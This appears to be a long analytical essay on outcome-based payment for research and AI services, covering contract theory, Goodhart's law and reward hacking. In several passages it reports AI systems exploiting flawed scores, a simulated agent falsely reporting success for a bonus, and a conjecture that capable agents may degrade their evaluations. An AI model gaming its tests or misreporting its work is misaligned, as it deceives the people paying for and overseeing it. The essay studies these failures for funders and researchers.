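These results show what a provider could get away with, but not that any provider does it. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) proposes charging by the character instead, so that a provider gains nothing by misreporting how the model split up its text, though the customer would still be paying for length. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026) observe in *Teaming Up with AI* that a flat subscription has the opposite fault, because the seller saves money by doing less.

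### Paying the seller for quality

Saig and colleagues propose paying according to a score that an automatic evaluator gives the answer. Suppose a weak model costs the seller $1 per attempt and passes the buyer's test 50 percent of the time, while a strong model costs $4 and passes 80 percent of the time. The buyer pays *t* for a pass and nothing for a failure. The seller will choose the strong model if

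0.80*t* − 4 ≥ 0.50*t* − 1

which means that *t* must be at least $10. In general,

payment for a pass ≥ (difference in cost) / (difference in pass rate)

If the weak model passed 70 percent of the time, the buyer would have to pay $30 for the same work by the same strong model. So the buyer pays most when the two models are hardest to tell apart, though it might then reasonably choose the weak one. Saig and colleagues found this pattern in data from two sets of programming problems. The easier set required larger payments because the weaker models did nearly as well on it. They also found that a buyer who knows only an upper limit on the seller's costs has to pay about 15 percent more.

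In practice the seller chooses how long the model works as well as which model to use. Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, let the seller choose both in secret and give it a fixed share of the value of the result. They assume that accuracy rises with the number of tokens *x* and then levels off:

accuracy = *M* × (1 − e^(−*kx*))

Here *M* is the best the model can do and *k* is how fast it gets there. Each model has a minimum share below which the seller won't spend any tokens. Suppose the weak model can reach 60 percent accuracy with a minimum share of 4 percent, and the strong model can reach 90 percent with a minimum share of 9 percent. By the paper's formulas, the seller uses the weak model until its share reaches about 42 percent, then switches. A buyer who offers 20 percent gets 48 percent accuracy and keeps value worth 38 points. A buyer who offers 42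 percent gets 71 percent accuracy and keeps 41 points. The buyer gains from offering the larger share only because it is large enough to cause the switch. At 35 percent, the seller would still use the weak model and the buyer would pay more for it.

All this assumes that the buyer can measure quality cheaply. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example where checking is too expensive. A good answer is worth $2 to the buyer, costs the seller $1 to produce, and costs the buyer another $1 to check. The seller has no reason to produce a good answer unless the buyer checks it, but a buyer who pays for both the answer and the check spends $2 and gains nothing.

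One proposed remedy is to make a cheap check first and an expensive one only when the cheap one suggests it is worthwhile. In a test on general questions, the cheap check was the length of the answer. Under the best contract, the buyer paid $0.03 for a long answer without further inspection. The buyer sent short answers to human judges and paid $0.47 if they preferred the answer to a reference text. The buyer did 14 percent better than under the best contract with a single kind of check. That figure depends on assumed values, such as $2 for each answer that beat the reference, and the questions were far simpler than research.

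### The company and the model

These contracts are designed for a seller that wants money. That seller is a company, and the model receives none of the payment. The model's behaviour depends on its training and on the instructions and resources it has for the task. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen treat AI agents as if they maximised income, and admit that this partly conflates the agents with their providers. They suggest that agents may absorb a provider's goals during training.

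As preliminary evidence they cite Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, whose performance on complex engineering tasks had declined. Its creator, Boris Cherny, attributed the decline to two design changes. One let the model set the length of its own thinking, and the other made medium its default effort setting. This seems to be evidence about the company rather than the model, because people at Anthropic chose the settings to use fewer tokens and produce faster answers, and the model's behaviour followed from them.

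Payment could still affect the model indirectly. Suppose an AI company earns a fee whenever its system finds a catalyst that passes a test. Its managers will want more passes. They can assign a better model or more computing time, which affects the next attempt. They can also train later models on similar problems, using a score that resembles the paid test. A model trained this way would act as if it were paid for each pass. It would also learn to exploit the test's faults, much as the boat-racing system learned to circle the lagoon, and could carry that habit into work for other customers.

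Some evidence supports the first part of this route. In *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, Su (2026) tested two language models on 60 tasks, with 240 runs in total. Describing incentives in the prompt had no detectable effect on success (p = 0.62). Giving the models more resources where a task needed them raised success on the hardest group of tasks from 60 to 100 percent, at 4.8 times the cost. A study of this size could have missed a small effect of wording, but the results suggest that promising a model a bonus works less well than paying a company that can give the model more resources.

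Su also simulated an agent that received a bonus whenever it reported success. Without verification, the bonus left the actual success rate almost unchanged, at about 55 percent, and the principal lost money. This result illustrates the danger more than proves it, because Su programmed the agent to report whatever paid best.

Evidence that companies train on what they are paid for is much thinner. Intercom, which sells a customer service agent called Fin, says in Built In's *In an AI-Driven Economy, What Are Customers Actually Paying For?* (2026) that charging only for successful resolutions forced it to improve the product faster. It had a financial reason to do so, since it charged $0.99 for each resolved conversation when it expected each one to cost $1.21, according to Rike and Buchanan (2026) in *Outcome Unit Gross Margin Is the Test of Outcome-Based AI Pricing*. Fin later became profitable.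 However, Intercom's account is a seller's favourable description of its own pricing, and it does not separate the effect of better training from that of cheaper models or other engineering.

### Ten teams with cheap attempts

In the ten-team example, a $3 million prize attracted the one team with a 60 percent chance of success and kept out the nine with a 5 percent chance each, because an attempt cost $1 million. If AI cuts that cost to $10,000 and leaves everyone's chances of success unchanged, the nine weak teams enter too. Even with all ten teams competing, and each working entry equally likely to be first, a weak team has about a 3 percent chance of winning the prize, which makes its entry worth about $89,000.

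Suppose also that the teams can't tell whether their own entries work, because AI output tends to look convincing either way. The funder then has to test every entry, at $200,000 each. The test passes every entry that works and 5 percent of those that don't.

| | Attempts cost $1 million | Attempts cost $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Teams that enter | 1 | 10 |
| Chance that at least one entry works | 60% | 75% |
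| Total spent on attempts | $1 million | $100,000 |
| Total spent on testing | $200,000 | $2 million |
| Share of passing entries that do not work | 3% | 30% |

In the last row, perhaps the most worrying, an average of 1.05 of the ten entries work and 8.95 do not. The test wrongly passes 5 percent of the 8.95, or about 0.45 entries, so nearly a third of the passes are mistakes. The test is no worse than before, but it is now applied to many more bad entries.

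The extra entrants raise the chance of a solution, but probably by less than the table implies, because the 75 percent figure is calculated on the assumption that the teams succeed or fail independently. Teams that use similar models may well have similar ideas. In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked twelve leading models to suggest hypotheses that would extend published papers. In materials science, ten suggestions from a single model amounted to about 2.9 distinct ideas, and using ten different models raised that to only 3.6.

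A funder who knew the new cost of an attempt could shrink the prize so that only the strong team had reason to enter. With a $100,000 prize, the strong team expects to gain $50,000 and a weak team expects to lose $5,000, so the funder needs to test only one entry. Ignoring the test's mistakes, a solution costs the funder about $430,000 on average with the small prize and $5.7 million with the large one. Giving all ten teams grants to cover their attempts would instead cost about $2.8 million per solution, nearly all of it for testing. Keeping weak teams out is therefore still valuable, but now because it reduces the number of tests.

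The cost of an AI attempt keeps changing, so a sponsor who announces a prize years ahead has to guess what an attempt will cost by the deadline. If it fell to $1,000 before then, the weak teams would find even the $100,000 prize worth entering.

### Ideas are cheaper than tests

The $200,000 test is a made-up example, but much of science has the same imbalance. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), an essay drawing on interviews with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, argues that AI agents have made ideas abundant while testing remains slow and expensive. An agent can search and rank a vast number of possible catalysts, but a chemist still has to make the promising ones and measure them in the lab.

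The essay opens with the microbiologist José Penadés, whose team had spent most of a decade working out how a family of superbugs spreads resistance to antibiotics. In 2024, before the team had published the answer, Penadés described the problem to Co-Scientist, Google DeepMind's research agent. Within two days it produced five possible explanations and ranked the team's own first. The result was impressive and would have saved years if it had come earlier. But Penadés could recognise the right answer because his laboratory had already done the work. A team that hadn't would still have needed to test the five explanations.

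Google DeepMind stands to benefit from publicly funded laboratories, which would make its agents more useful, but its own record supports the argument. Its GNoME system predicted 2.2 million crystal structures, and Bisht and colleagues report that independent researchers had made 736 of them by the time of publication. An assessment they cite found that the overwhelming majority of the proposed structures were not new, could not be made with current methods, or had no evident use.

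Mathematics and some of computer science are exceptions, because a computer can check a formal proof. Elsewhere, automated laboratories may help, and the US National Science Foundation has committed $100 million to a network of them. These laboratories are expensive and suit only some fields, and a robot cannot make cells grow faster. Google DeepMind wants funders to invest in automated laboratories and to rent out bench space and time on existing equipment. The sponsor of a catalyst prize may therefore do more good by spending another million dollars on tests than by adding it to the prize.

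### Drift toward problems with a score

When testing is scarce, researchers have a reason to choose problems that a computer can score. Bisht and colleagues call the result the McNamara fallacy, after Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary known for relying on statistics in the Vietnam War. An institution commits this fallacy when it measures what is easy to measure, ignores the rest, and eventually acts as if the rest did not exist.

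Bisht and colleagues' main example is the search for a solid electrolyte, the material that carries charged particles inside a new type of battery. A program can optimise how well a candidate material conducts, but a useful battery also needs one that stays stable where it touches the electrodes and that a factory can produce in quantity. People decide which of these matters most before the AI starts. Bisht and colleagues argue that a powerful tool distorts that decision, because researchers start looking for problems that suit the tool.

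Hao and colleagues analysed 41.3 million papers and found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, and received nearly five times as many citations. Yet AI adoption was associated with a 4.63 percent fall in the range of topics that scientists studied collectively. This is a modest narrowing, and the study was about scientists using AI as a tool, not about autonomous agents or payment by result. Still, paying only for results that a computer can score could make the narrowing worse by adding a financial incentive to an existing tendency.

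The best reply is that people can make more problems scorable, and that science often advances this way. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, solved a problem that scientists had stated formally fifty years earlier and could check against experiments. The problem was important even though it could be scored. Bisht and colleagues themselves recommend using scientific simulations to check the work of AI systems during training. Human scientists also drift toward safe, incremental projects, so an AI's choice of problems should be compared with theirs rather than with an ideal.

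Scoring research by simulation works well where the simulation is accurate. In materials science, one standard calculation takes hours and gives only a proxy for whether a material is stable, while an attempt to make the material can take months. Training an AI system on the calculation would make it better at scoring well on the calculation, but not necessarily at finding stable materials. Some goals, such as deciding which battery problem most needs solving, have no simulation. A funder can support work on those goals with grants, but it has to set the money aside deliberately, because the scorable problems will produce results sooner and look like better value.

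### What AI companies now offer

AI companies have begun to charge for results, though mostly in customer support, where a result arrives within minutes. The Information's *OpenAI Starts Letting Some Customers Pay Only When the AI Works* (August 2026) reports that OpenAI has started to let some large customers pay only when its AI completes a task. The report relies on a single source, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Lets Some Customers Pay Only When AI Performs* (2026). OpenAI has not announced the offer, and its published business prices are still per user, credit or token, according to Subscription Insider's *OpenAI Lets Some Customers Pay Only When AI Works, Report Says*.

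Other companies are also moving toward charging for results. Salesforce negotiates contracts in which the price of its agents depends on how much they increase a client's revenue or cut its costs. In a 2026 survey that Rike and Buchanan cite, 23 percent of companies building AI products used outcome-based pricing, up from 18 percent six months earlier. OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, predicted in July 2026 that corporate technology departments would give more attention to such pricing within a year (Chang, 2026, *OpenAI chair says enterprise AI will shift from token costs to outcomes*). Taylor also co-founded Sierra, which sells customer service AI on these terms, so the prediction is partly about Taylor's own business.

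The obvious limit is knowing who caused the result. The payments company Stripe warns that a rise in sales could come from a marketing campaign or the time of year, and that customers may dispute the bill. Brynjolfsson and Petropoulos (2026), in *Pricing Consulting Services in the Age of Agentic AI*, express the trade-off as a ratio:

(weight on outcomes) / (weight on inputs) = (noise in the cost signal) / (noise in the outcome signal)

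If a client's information about results is four times as noisy as its information about costs, its payments should depend four times as heavily on inputs as on results. AI makes hours a worse guide to cost, because a consultant can now produce the same report in a week or an afternoon, and this favours paying for outcomes. An AI agent can also record its own performance in detail. But these records do not show whether the agent or something else raised sales, so Brynjolfsson and Petropoulos expect many contracts to keep combining payment for inputs with payment for outcomes. The same difficulty arises in research, where a catalyst's success may be due partly to the model, the chemists who chose the problem and the laboratory that rejected the failures.

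OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, have suggested giving biotechnology companies free use of its AI in exchange for royalties on any drugs they develop. Albergotti (2026), in *Why OpenAI’s drug royalties proposal won’t work*, an opinion piece for the news site Semafor, compares this to giving Stephen King free word-processing software in exchange for a share of his next book. Albergotti objects that the bottleneck is clinical trials, whose costs keep rising, rather than finding candidate drugs. Drugs designed with AI do better than others in the first phase of trials, which tests safety, but are no more likely to win approval.

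The comparison is a little unfair, since a word processor does not suggest plots, but the main point holds. A royalty is a good outcome payment in one respect, because it depends on people buying a finished drug and not on a laboratory score. But a drug has to get through trials before it can be sold, and most of the cost and risk lies there, so a drug company has little reason to give up much of its revenue for help with the cheaper part of the work. Altman replied that OpenAI was not doing this yet, but might come to see itself as an investor in scientific projects that need a lot of capital. If OpenAI helped to pay for the trials, it would bear a real share of the loss when a drug failed and supply the finance that research teams paid by result usually lack.

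### Grants of $100 million

Cheap AI labour can also be an argument for push funding. One AI safety researcher, who thinks very capable AI may be close, wants funders to spend $1 billion to $50 billion a year on safety over the next two or three years. Ordinary grants could not absorb that much, so the researcher proposes grants that would let a team spend $100 million or more on computing and AI models once it found a way to turn that spending into useful safety work. Funders would announce the programme in advance so that a team with a promising method could expect a quick decision about running it at full scale.

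As with any grant, the funder pays even if the research fails. Here it also pays for testing, which could cost much more than the grant. At the prices in the ten-team example, $100 million would buy 10,000 attempts, and testing them all would cost $2 billion.

The funder also needs a proxy, some sign that a method works, before paying to expand that method. The researcher considers automated searches for dangerous behaviour in AI models a good candidate, partly because a team can count the cases it finds and try to find more. Designing realistic evaluations is harder to scale because somebody has to judge whether they are realistic. Conceptual research on alignment would be the most valuable target, but the researcher is least sure how to automate it. Bisht and colleagues describe much the same drift toward countable work, though here it appears without any outcome-based payment.

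The researcher accepts that teams may end up gaming every measure, and says that a programme where this keeps happening should probably stop. That is sensible, but the funder would need some check other than the measure to notice the gaming. One critic doubted that a large count of alarming findings would show that the risk had fallen by an amount worth $100 million. Another feared that separate organisations would each work in isolation to raise their own score. A third pointed out that these grants would take up grantmakers' scarce time. A single grant of $100 million may take less time than a hundred grants of $1 million, but a mistake about it would be a hundred times as expensive as a mistake about one of the smaller grants.

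## Why a paid measure separates from the goal

Paying for a measure can pull work away from the goal even when every team is honest. Economists have mostly explained this by where people put their effort. Another explanation, from statistics, concerns how a funder picks a winner. The explanations don't all lead to the same advice. In one case the funder should not pay for the measure at all, and in another it should just pay less for it.

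### Work that nobody measures

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, tried to explain why employers often pay fixed wages when standard theory implied that they would pay for results wherever they could measure them. Even contracts for home renovation rarely include a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common and easy to measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom argued that the builder has other duties that the homeowner cannot measure, such as attention to detail, and that a bonus for speed would lead the builder to spend less time on them.

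The catalyst prize has the same problem. Suppose a laboratory has 100 units of effort to divide between raising the one-hour yield (*x*) and making the material durable (*y*), and the foundation can measure only the yield. A factory cannot use a material that fails on either count, so let

value = √(*x* × *y*)

If the foundation pays only for yield, the laboratory puts all its effort into yield, and the value is √(100 × 0), or zero. If the foundation pays a flat wage and the laboratory is content to split its effort evenly, the value is √(50 × 50), or 50. The flat wage produces more value even if the foundation can measure yield perfectly.

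Working harder does not easily make up the difference. A laboratory with some professional pride might keep 10 units for durability regardless of the contract. It would then have to put 250 units into yield to match the result under the flat wage, since √(250 × 10) is also 50.

The result depends on strong assumptions. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that the cost of effort depends only on the total, so more work on yield raises the cost of work on durability. If the tasks helped each other, for instance because a purer material was both more active and longer-lasting, paying for yield would improve durability too, and their general formula would give a larger bonus. They also assume that neglecting the unmeasured task ruins the product. If the value were *x* + *y*, putting all 100 units into yield would be as good as an even split.

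The most doubtful assumption for research contracts is that the laboratory will work without a bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people like working up to a point, and that below that point they don't mind which task they do. This describes many salaried scientists fairly well, but not a firm set up to win prizes. It is also a poor description of an AI company, because a company paid a flat fee saves money by running its model less.

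A bonus can become useful again when the people receiving it care about the badly measured activity. *The Value of Non-Value-Maximizing Managers* (2026), which is about companies that pursue both profit and social impact, finds that it can be best to appoint a manager who cares too much about the badly measured activity and to pay strongly for the other one. A laboratory that cares too much about durability might, if left alone, put 20% of its effort into yield and 80% into durability, for a value of 40. A bonus on yield that evened out the split would raise the value to 50, but the same bonus would ruin the work of a laboratory that cared only about money.

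### Effort in the wrong direction

A bonus can also misdirect effort when tasks do not compete. Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, describes a performance measure by two numbers, its distortion and its risk. Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, works through a simple version that leaves out risk by assuming the agent cares only about average income.

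Suppose a team chooses how much to do of two things, *a*₁ (raising first-hour activity) and *a*₂ (improving durability). The value to the foundation and the measured performance are

value = *f*₁*a*₁ + *f*₂*a*₂

measure = *g*₁*a*₁ + *g*₂*a*₂

The *f*s describe what the goal needs and the *g*s what the test picks up. The team's cost is ½*a*₁² + ½*a*₂², so each further unit of effort costs more than the last. The team earns a salary plus a bonus *b* for each unit of the measure. It does best by setting

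*a*₁ = *b* × *g*₁ and *a*₂ = *b* × *g*₂

The surplus, which is value minus cost, is then

*b*(*f*₁*g*₁ + *f*₂*g*₂) − ½*b*²(*g*₁² + *g*₂²)

The first part grows in proportion to the bonus and the second with its square, so the surplus rises, peaks and falls. It peaks when

*b* = (*f*₁*g*₁ + *f*₂*g*₂) / (*g*₁² + *g*₂²)

If the foundation could pay for value directly, the team would set *a*₁ = *f*₁ and *a*₂ = *f*₂, and the surplus would be ½(*f*₁² + *f*₂²). Putting the best bonus into the surplus and dividing by this ideal gives

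share of possible surplus = (*f*₁*g*₁ + *f*₂*g*₂)² / [(*f*₁² + *f*₂²)(*g*₁² + *g*₂²)] = cos²θ

θ is the angle between the arrows from the origin to (*f*₁, *f*₂) and (*g*₁, *g*₂) on a graph whose axes are the two kinds of effort. The best bonus captures 75 percent of the possible surplus when θ is 30 degrees, half when it is 45 degrees, and none when it is 90 degrees.

The foundation's one-hour test measures activity but not durability, so its arrow is (1, 0). If durability matters to the factory about 1.73 times as much as activity, the goal's arrow is (1, 1.73), and the angle between the two arrows is 60 degrees. With the best bonus, which is 1, the team produces a value of 1 at a cost of 0.5. The surplus is 0.5, or 25 percent of the surplus of 2 that paying for value directly would have produced.

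A funder who raised the bonus to improve on this result would make it worse. With a bonus of 2, the team produces a value of 2 at a cost of 2, leaving no surplus. At any angle below 90 degrees, doubling the best bonus eliminates the whole gain, and raising it further causes a loss.

The angle can also change while the test stays the same. Suppose the test captures everything the foundation wants, so the angle is zero and a bonus of 1 is right. Then somebody finds a way to prepare the sample that doesn't help the factory but raises the measure three times as much per unit of effort as real chemistry does. The goal's arrow is now (1, 0) and the test's is (1, 3), and the share drops from 100 percent to 10. If the foundation leaves the bonus at 1, the team puts 1 unit of effort into chemistry and 3 into the trick. The measure reads 10, and the foundation pays a bonus of 10 for something worth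 1. An AI agent that tries thousands of variations seems more likely than a small team of chemists to find such a trick.

Gibbons credits Baker with clearing up the common confusion between a good measure and one that correlates strongly with the goal. A company's earnings and its share price may rise and fall together because the business cycle moves both, but a manager paid on earnings will still neglect the long run. Similarly, a batch of unusually pure ingredients could raise yields in the laboratory and the factory in the same month. The foundation's records would show a strong correlation, but the foundation could not use it to predict what happens when a team works on the laboratory yield alone.

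Adding measures can help. *Performance Measure Congruity and the Balanced Scorecard* (Budde, 2007) extends the cos²θ result to several measures and shows that a funder with as many independent measures as there are kinds of effort can recover the whole surplus. For the catalyst, that would mean adding a durability test. But a court must be able to check every measure, and the foundation wanted to avoid the durability test.

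In Baker's model, a team does nothing without a bonus, so the right bonus is never worse than none. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a bonus can be worse than none because the team already does useful work, which it stops doing when offered the bonus. A funder deciding whether to pay for an imperfect measure should therefore ask what the team would do if it were not paid for results.

### Picking the best of many attempts

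Picking the best score can mislead a funder even if nobody changes their behavior because of the payment. Suppose a program produces catalysts at random and the foundation pays for the one with the best score. Each score is the material's true value plus an error, which covers everything that affects the laboratory test but not the factory. In this example, the true value and the error each follow a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with an average of zero and about two-thirds of cases between −1 and 1.

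Value and error vary equally, so on average half of any score is true value. The sum of the two has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41, and the largest of ten standard normal draws averages 1.54. The best of ten attempts therefore scores about 1.54 × 1.41 = 2.18 on average, and its expected true value is half that, 1.09. The last column of the table is for a different kind of error.

| Attempts | Best score, normal error | True value of the winner, normal error | True value of the winner, 1% of tests faulty |
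|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 0.65 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 0.00 |

With normally distributed error, the winner is on average worth less than its score, and the gap grows with the number of attempts. The winner's value also grows, so more attempts are still worthwhile if they cost little. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of AI agents, calls this the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat, because a funder who knows the size of the error can discount the score. The discount doesn't change who wins, but with it the foundation would pay for a score of 4.58 as if it were 2.29.

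The last column assumes that one test in a hundred has a fault. It also assumes that the faults are so large and varied that the entry with the largest one wins, even though its true value is no better than average. With ten attempts, there is a 90 percent chance of no fault, and the result is nearly as good as before. With 1,000 attempts, a fault is almost certain, so the foundation pays for a random material. It would do best to stop after 20 or 25 attempts.

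These faults are a crude example of a heavy-tailed error, in which extreme values are rare but much more common than on a bell curve. An entry can reach a score of 10 through different combinations of value and error. If both are normally distributed, a value of 5 with an error of 5 is about 70 billion times as likely as a value of 0 with an error of 10, so high scores come from entries that are both good and lucky. But if the likelihood of a large error shrinks only with the cube of its size, an error of 10 with no value is more than 30,000 times as likely as the even split. A very high score is then a sign of a very large error and is almost no evidence of value.

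Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove general versions of both cases. If the error is heavy-tailed, independent of value, and has a sufficiently heavier tail than value does, then as the threshold rises, the average value of entries above it approaches the average for all entries. If the error is independent and its tail is light enough, and value has no upper limit, the average value above the threshold rises without limit. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that very heavy-tailed errors can cause a loss as well as remove the gain, because among the top entries a higher score then goes with a lower value.

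In all these results, the error's tail matters only relative to the goal's tail. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) attempts to formalise this comparison without assuming that error and value are independent. The comparison is mildly good news for research funders. A few discoveries are worth far more than all the rest, so the value of research probably has a heavy tail too.

Kwa and colleagues tested whether real errors are heavy-tailed by examining two reward models, which are programs that score a language model's answers during training. Scores for 16,000 generated texts were close to normally distributed, and a deliberate search for texts with extreme scores found no very large ones. They conclude that the errors are probably light-tailed for now, but warn that their reassuring theorem requires errors to be independent of true quality, which is unlikely. *Tail-Aware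 Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) deliberately made the scores heavy-tailed. As training went on, the score kept rising while a stronger evaluator's rating rose and then collapsed, as in the last column of the table.

Developers commonly limit this kind of damage with a penalty for moving far from the model's original behaviour. Kwa and colleagues prove that this penalty is not enough when the scorer's errors are heavy-tailed. For example, a model could behave normally 999 times out of 1,000 and once produce an output that the scorer overrates by 10,000 points. Its average score would rise by 10 points, although its behaviour had hardly changed.

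A limit on the score works better. A catalyst's yield cannot exceed 100 percent, so the foundation can reject a reading of 300 percent as a fault. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, find that with a capped reward and a penalty for changing the model's behavior, the best reward gives the maximum to every answer above a threshold and nothing to those below, instead of matching the user's valuation of each answer. In their example, a model initially gives a politically slanted answer 90 percent of the time, and the user values a slanted answer at 1 and a neutral one at 2. Rewarding the model with those values gives the user an average of 1.23, while rewarding it with 0 and 3 gives 1.69.

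That all-or-nothing reward closely resembles the catalyst prize, but a human team can respond to a threshold in a way that Wang and colleagues' model does not allow. A team whose material reliably yields 75 percent will never win a prize set at 80. If the team makes the material erratic, with the same average yield but a standard deviation of 10 points, the material will reach 80 percent 31 percent of the time. Barron, Georgiadis and Swinkels (2018), in *Optimal Contracts with a Risk-Taking Agent*, study agents who can freely add such noise. They find that if the agent cares only about average income and cannot be made to pay money back, the principal does best to pay in proportion to output, which a threshold prize does not do.

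### Causal and adversarial failure

Manheim and Garrabrant call the best-of-ten problem regressional. It is one of their four variants of Goodhart's law.

The extremal variant occurs when selection goes beyond the range in which anyone has observed the relationship between proxy and goal. Perhaps all the foundation's past evidence came from materials with yields between 20 and 60 percent, and those with higher yields also lasted longer. A material that reaches 80 percent may be so reactive that it wears out in a week. *Embedded Agency* points out that this variant is harder to foresee than the regressional one because the change is sudden. From outside it can look like the faulty tests, because results are good up to a point and bad after that, but here the test is accurate and the relationship between proxy and goal has changed.

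Causal failure occurs when the proxy was correlated with the goal but did not cause it. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) notes that intervening on one may then fail to affect the other. For example, careful chemists may in the past have made materials that had high yields and also lasted, but a team can raise the yield without any of that care by grinding its powder finer. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example from AI training. Long answers tend to be better because informative answers are longer, but training against a scorer that has learned to favour length will produce longer answers that are no better. Baker's angle puts a number on this failure, since it depends on how far the goal moves when effort moves the measure.

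Adversarial failure happens when somebody who knows the measure sets out to exploit it, as the imaginary Coating and Software teams did. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* describes this failure as unlikely in its own experiments because the models of 2022 were too weak, and warns that its findings might not hold once models are capable enough to exploit the measure this way.

| Variant | How it would affect the catalyst prize | What the foundation could do |
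|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The winner was partly lucky | Discount the score |
| Extremal | Materials above 80 percent wear out fast | Test durability at high yields before setting the threshold |
| Causal | Finer grinding raises yield but not durability | Change the proxy on purpose and see if the goal moves |
| Adversarial | A team tunes its material for sixty minutes | Change the test, and expect the team to adapt |

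*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the scheme's "adversarial" category is too broad to be very useful, and that the regressional kind doesn't feel like what Goodhart's original law was about. Both complaints seem fair. Goodhart was describing what happens after a central bank acts on a statistic, whereas nobody's behaviour changes in the best-of-ten calculation.

AI also makes the adversarial variant harder to distinguish from the others. The simulated hand only appeared to hold its object because training kept the movements that scored well, without any intent to fool the judges. A wide enough search will find the same trick as a cunning opponent, so a funder who trusts the people running the search still has to check for tricks.

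### Is reward hacking inevitable?

In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) set out to prove that any optimised AI agent will neglect whatever its evaluation leaves out, however its developers train it. They start from four axioms they consider undeniable: work has several qualities, an evaluation has fewer dimensions than the work, the agent responds to the evaluation, and the agent's resources are limited.

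In their model, the agent follows a mixture of the score and the real goal. A number λ sets the mixture: at 0 the agent would follow only the goal, and at 1 only the score. If a quality has weight *w* in the goal and *r* in the score, the agent behaves as if its weight were

λ*r* + (1 − λ)*w* for a quality that the evaluation covers

(1 − λ)*w* for a quality that it does not

Qualities the evaluation leaves out always lose some weight relative to those it measures, so the agent puts too little effort into the omitted qualities and the principal gets less than it could have.

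The proof is sound given these formulas, but the loss can be very small. Suppose yield and durability each have weight 1 in the goal, the test gives yield a weight of 1, and each quality equals the square root of the effort spent on it. With 100 units of effort, the best split is 50 to 50, for a total value of 14.1. If λ is 0.5, the agent splits its effort 80 to 20 and produces a total value of 13.4, a loss of about 5 percent. The loss is 23 percent if λ is 0.9, but less than 0.2 percent if λ is 0.1, which a funder would hardly notice.

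The step from the axioms to the formulas is a more serious problem. The axiom on evaluation requires only that the score have fewer dimensions than the work, and Wang and Huang say they put no restriction on its form. Their formulas make the much stronger assumption that some qualities have no effect on the score. Suppose the foundation pays for a factory's total output over a year. The axiom holds because output is one number, while a catalyst has at least two qualities, such as activity and durability. But both of these raise the output. If they raise it in the proportions that the foundation cares about, the agent splits its effort between them correctly.

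Wang and Huang anticipate a similar objection and reply that a single score can steer an agent in only one direction, leaving every other direction uncontrolled. That is true, but the goal in their own model is a weighted sum of the qualities, so it is also a single number and needs only one direction. Baker's angle already measures whether the two directions match, which is what matters. This leaves only the theorem's conditional claim that if an evaluation gives no weight to something that matters, an agent that responds to the evaluation will do too little of it. This is essentially Holmstrom and Milgrom's result, and Wang and Huang acknowledge drawing on it.

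They also argue that the problem gets worse as agents gain tools, such as web search or control of a laboratory robot. Their fifth axiom is that the number of qualities grows with the number of pairs of tools, because each pair can be combined well or badly. If half of all pairs interact, 10 tools bring at least 33 qualities and 100 tools about 2,600. A developer who writes three checks per tool would cover roughly 90 percent of the qualities with 10 tools and 12 percent with 100.

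Coverage does shrink under those assumptions. Wang and Huang conclude that harm must therefore grow, but they rely on a link between coverage and harm that their earlier proposition does not establish. A thousand unchecked interactions that hardly matter would greatly reduce coverage but do almost no damage. A test of the finished product would also catch many of the interactions without listing them.

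Wang and Huang suggest calculating in advance which qualities an agent will neglect by comparing the weights in the score with the weights in the goal. A funder with a poor proxy usually doesn't know the weights in the goal. Still, listing the qualities that matter and marking the unrewarded ones takes little effort, and the foundation would have found durability among the unrewarded ones in an afternoon.

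Finally, they conjecture that above some level of capability, an agent gains more from making the evaluation worse than from doing better work, and that past this point a more capable agent could leave its principal worse off. They say their proof is incomplete. A milder version assumes only that more capable agents produce longer and more intricate work, which a fixed evaluation judges less accurately even when the agents behave well.

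*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives a better reason to expect scores to leave something out. It measures how many bits of information about the designer's preferences a score contains. Under the paper's conditions, an extremely capable agent that maximises a fixed score over outcomes will do worse than an agent acting at random, unless the score contains an impractically large amount of information. Random or simple behaviour is safe under the same conditions. Limiting the agent's capability by the right amount makes the results valuable.

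The agents they have in mind could rearrange much of the world, unlike those in a catalyst contest. But the faulty tests led to a similar conclusion in a different way, because a search that was useful with 20 materials became worthless with 1,000. A funder therefore cannot call a proxy safe without saying how hard somebody will search for high scores.

### When a proxy is safe to pay for

The foundation could check most of the conditions before it announces its prize. The most important condition is that the work teams do to raise the proxy also advances the goal. Old records can't establish this because they come from chemists who weren't being paid for yield. The foundation could instead run a small trial, in which it offers a few teams a modest bonus for the one-hour yield and then tests whether their improved materials also do better in a factory. The trial might miss some ways of raising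 the yield that don't help in the factory, because teams might look for them only if offered a million dollars.

Important work that the proxy ignores also has to get done, whether as a by-product of the measured work or because the team cares enough to do it anyway. A grant to a university chemist who is curious about why catalysts decay has a reasonable chance of meeting this condition, but a prize open to anyone does not, because entrants who skip durability will reach 80 percent first.

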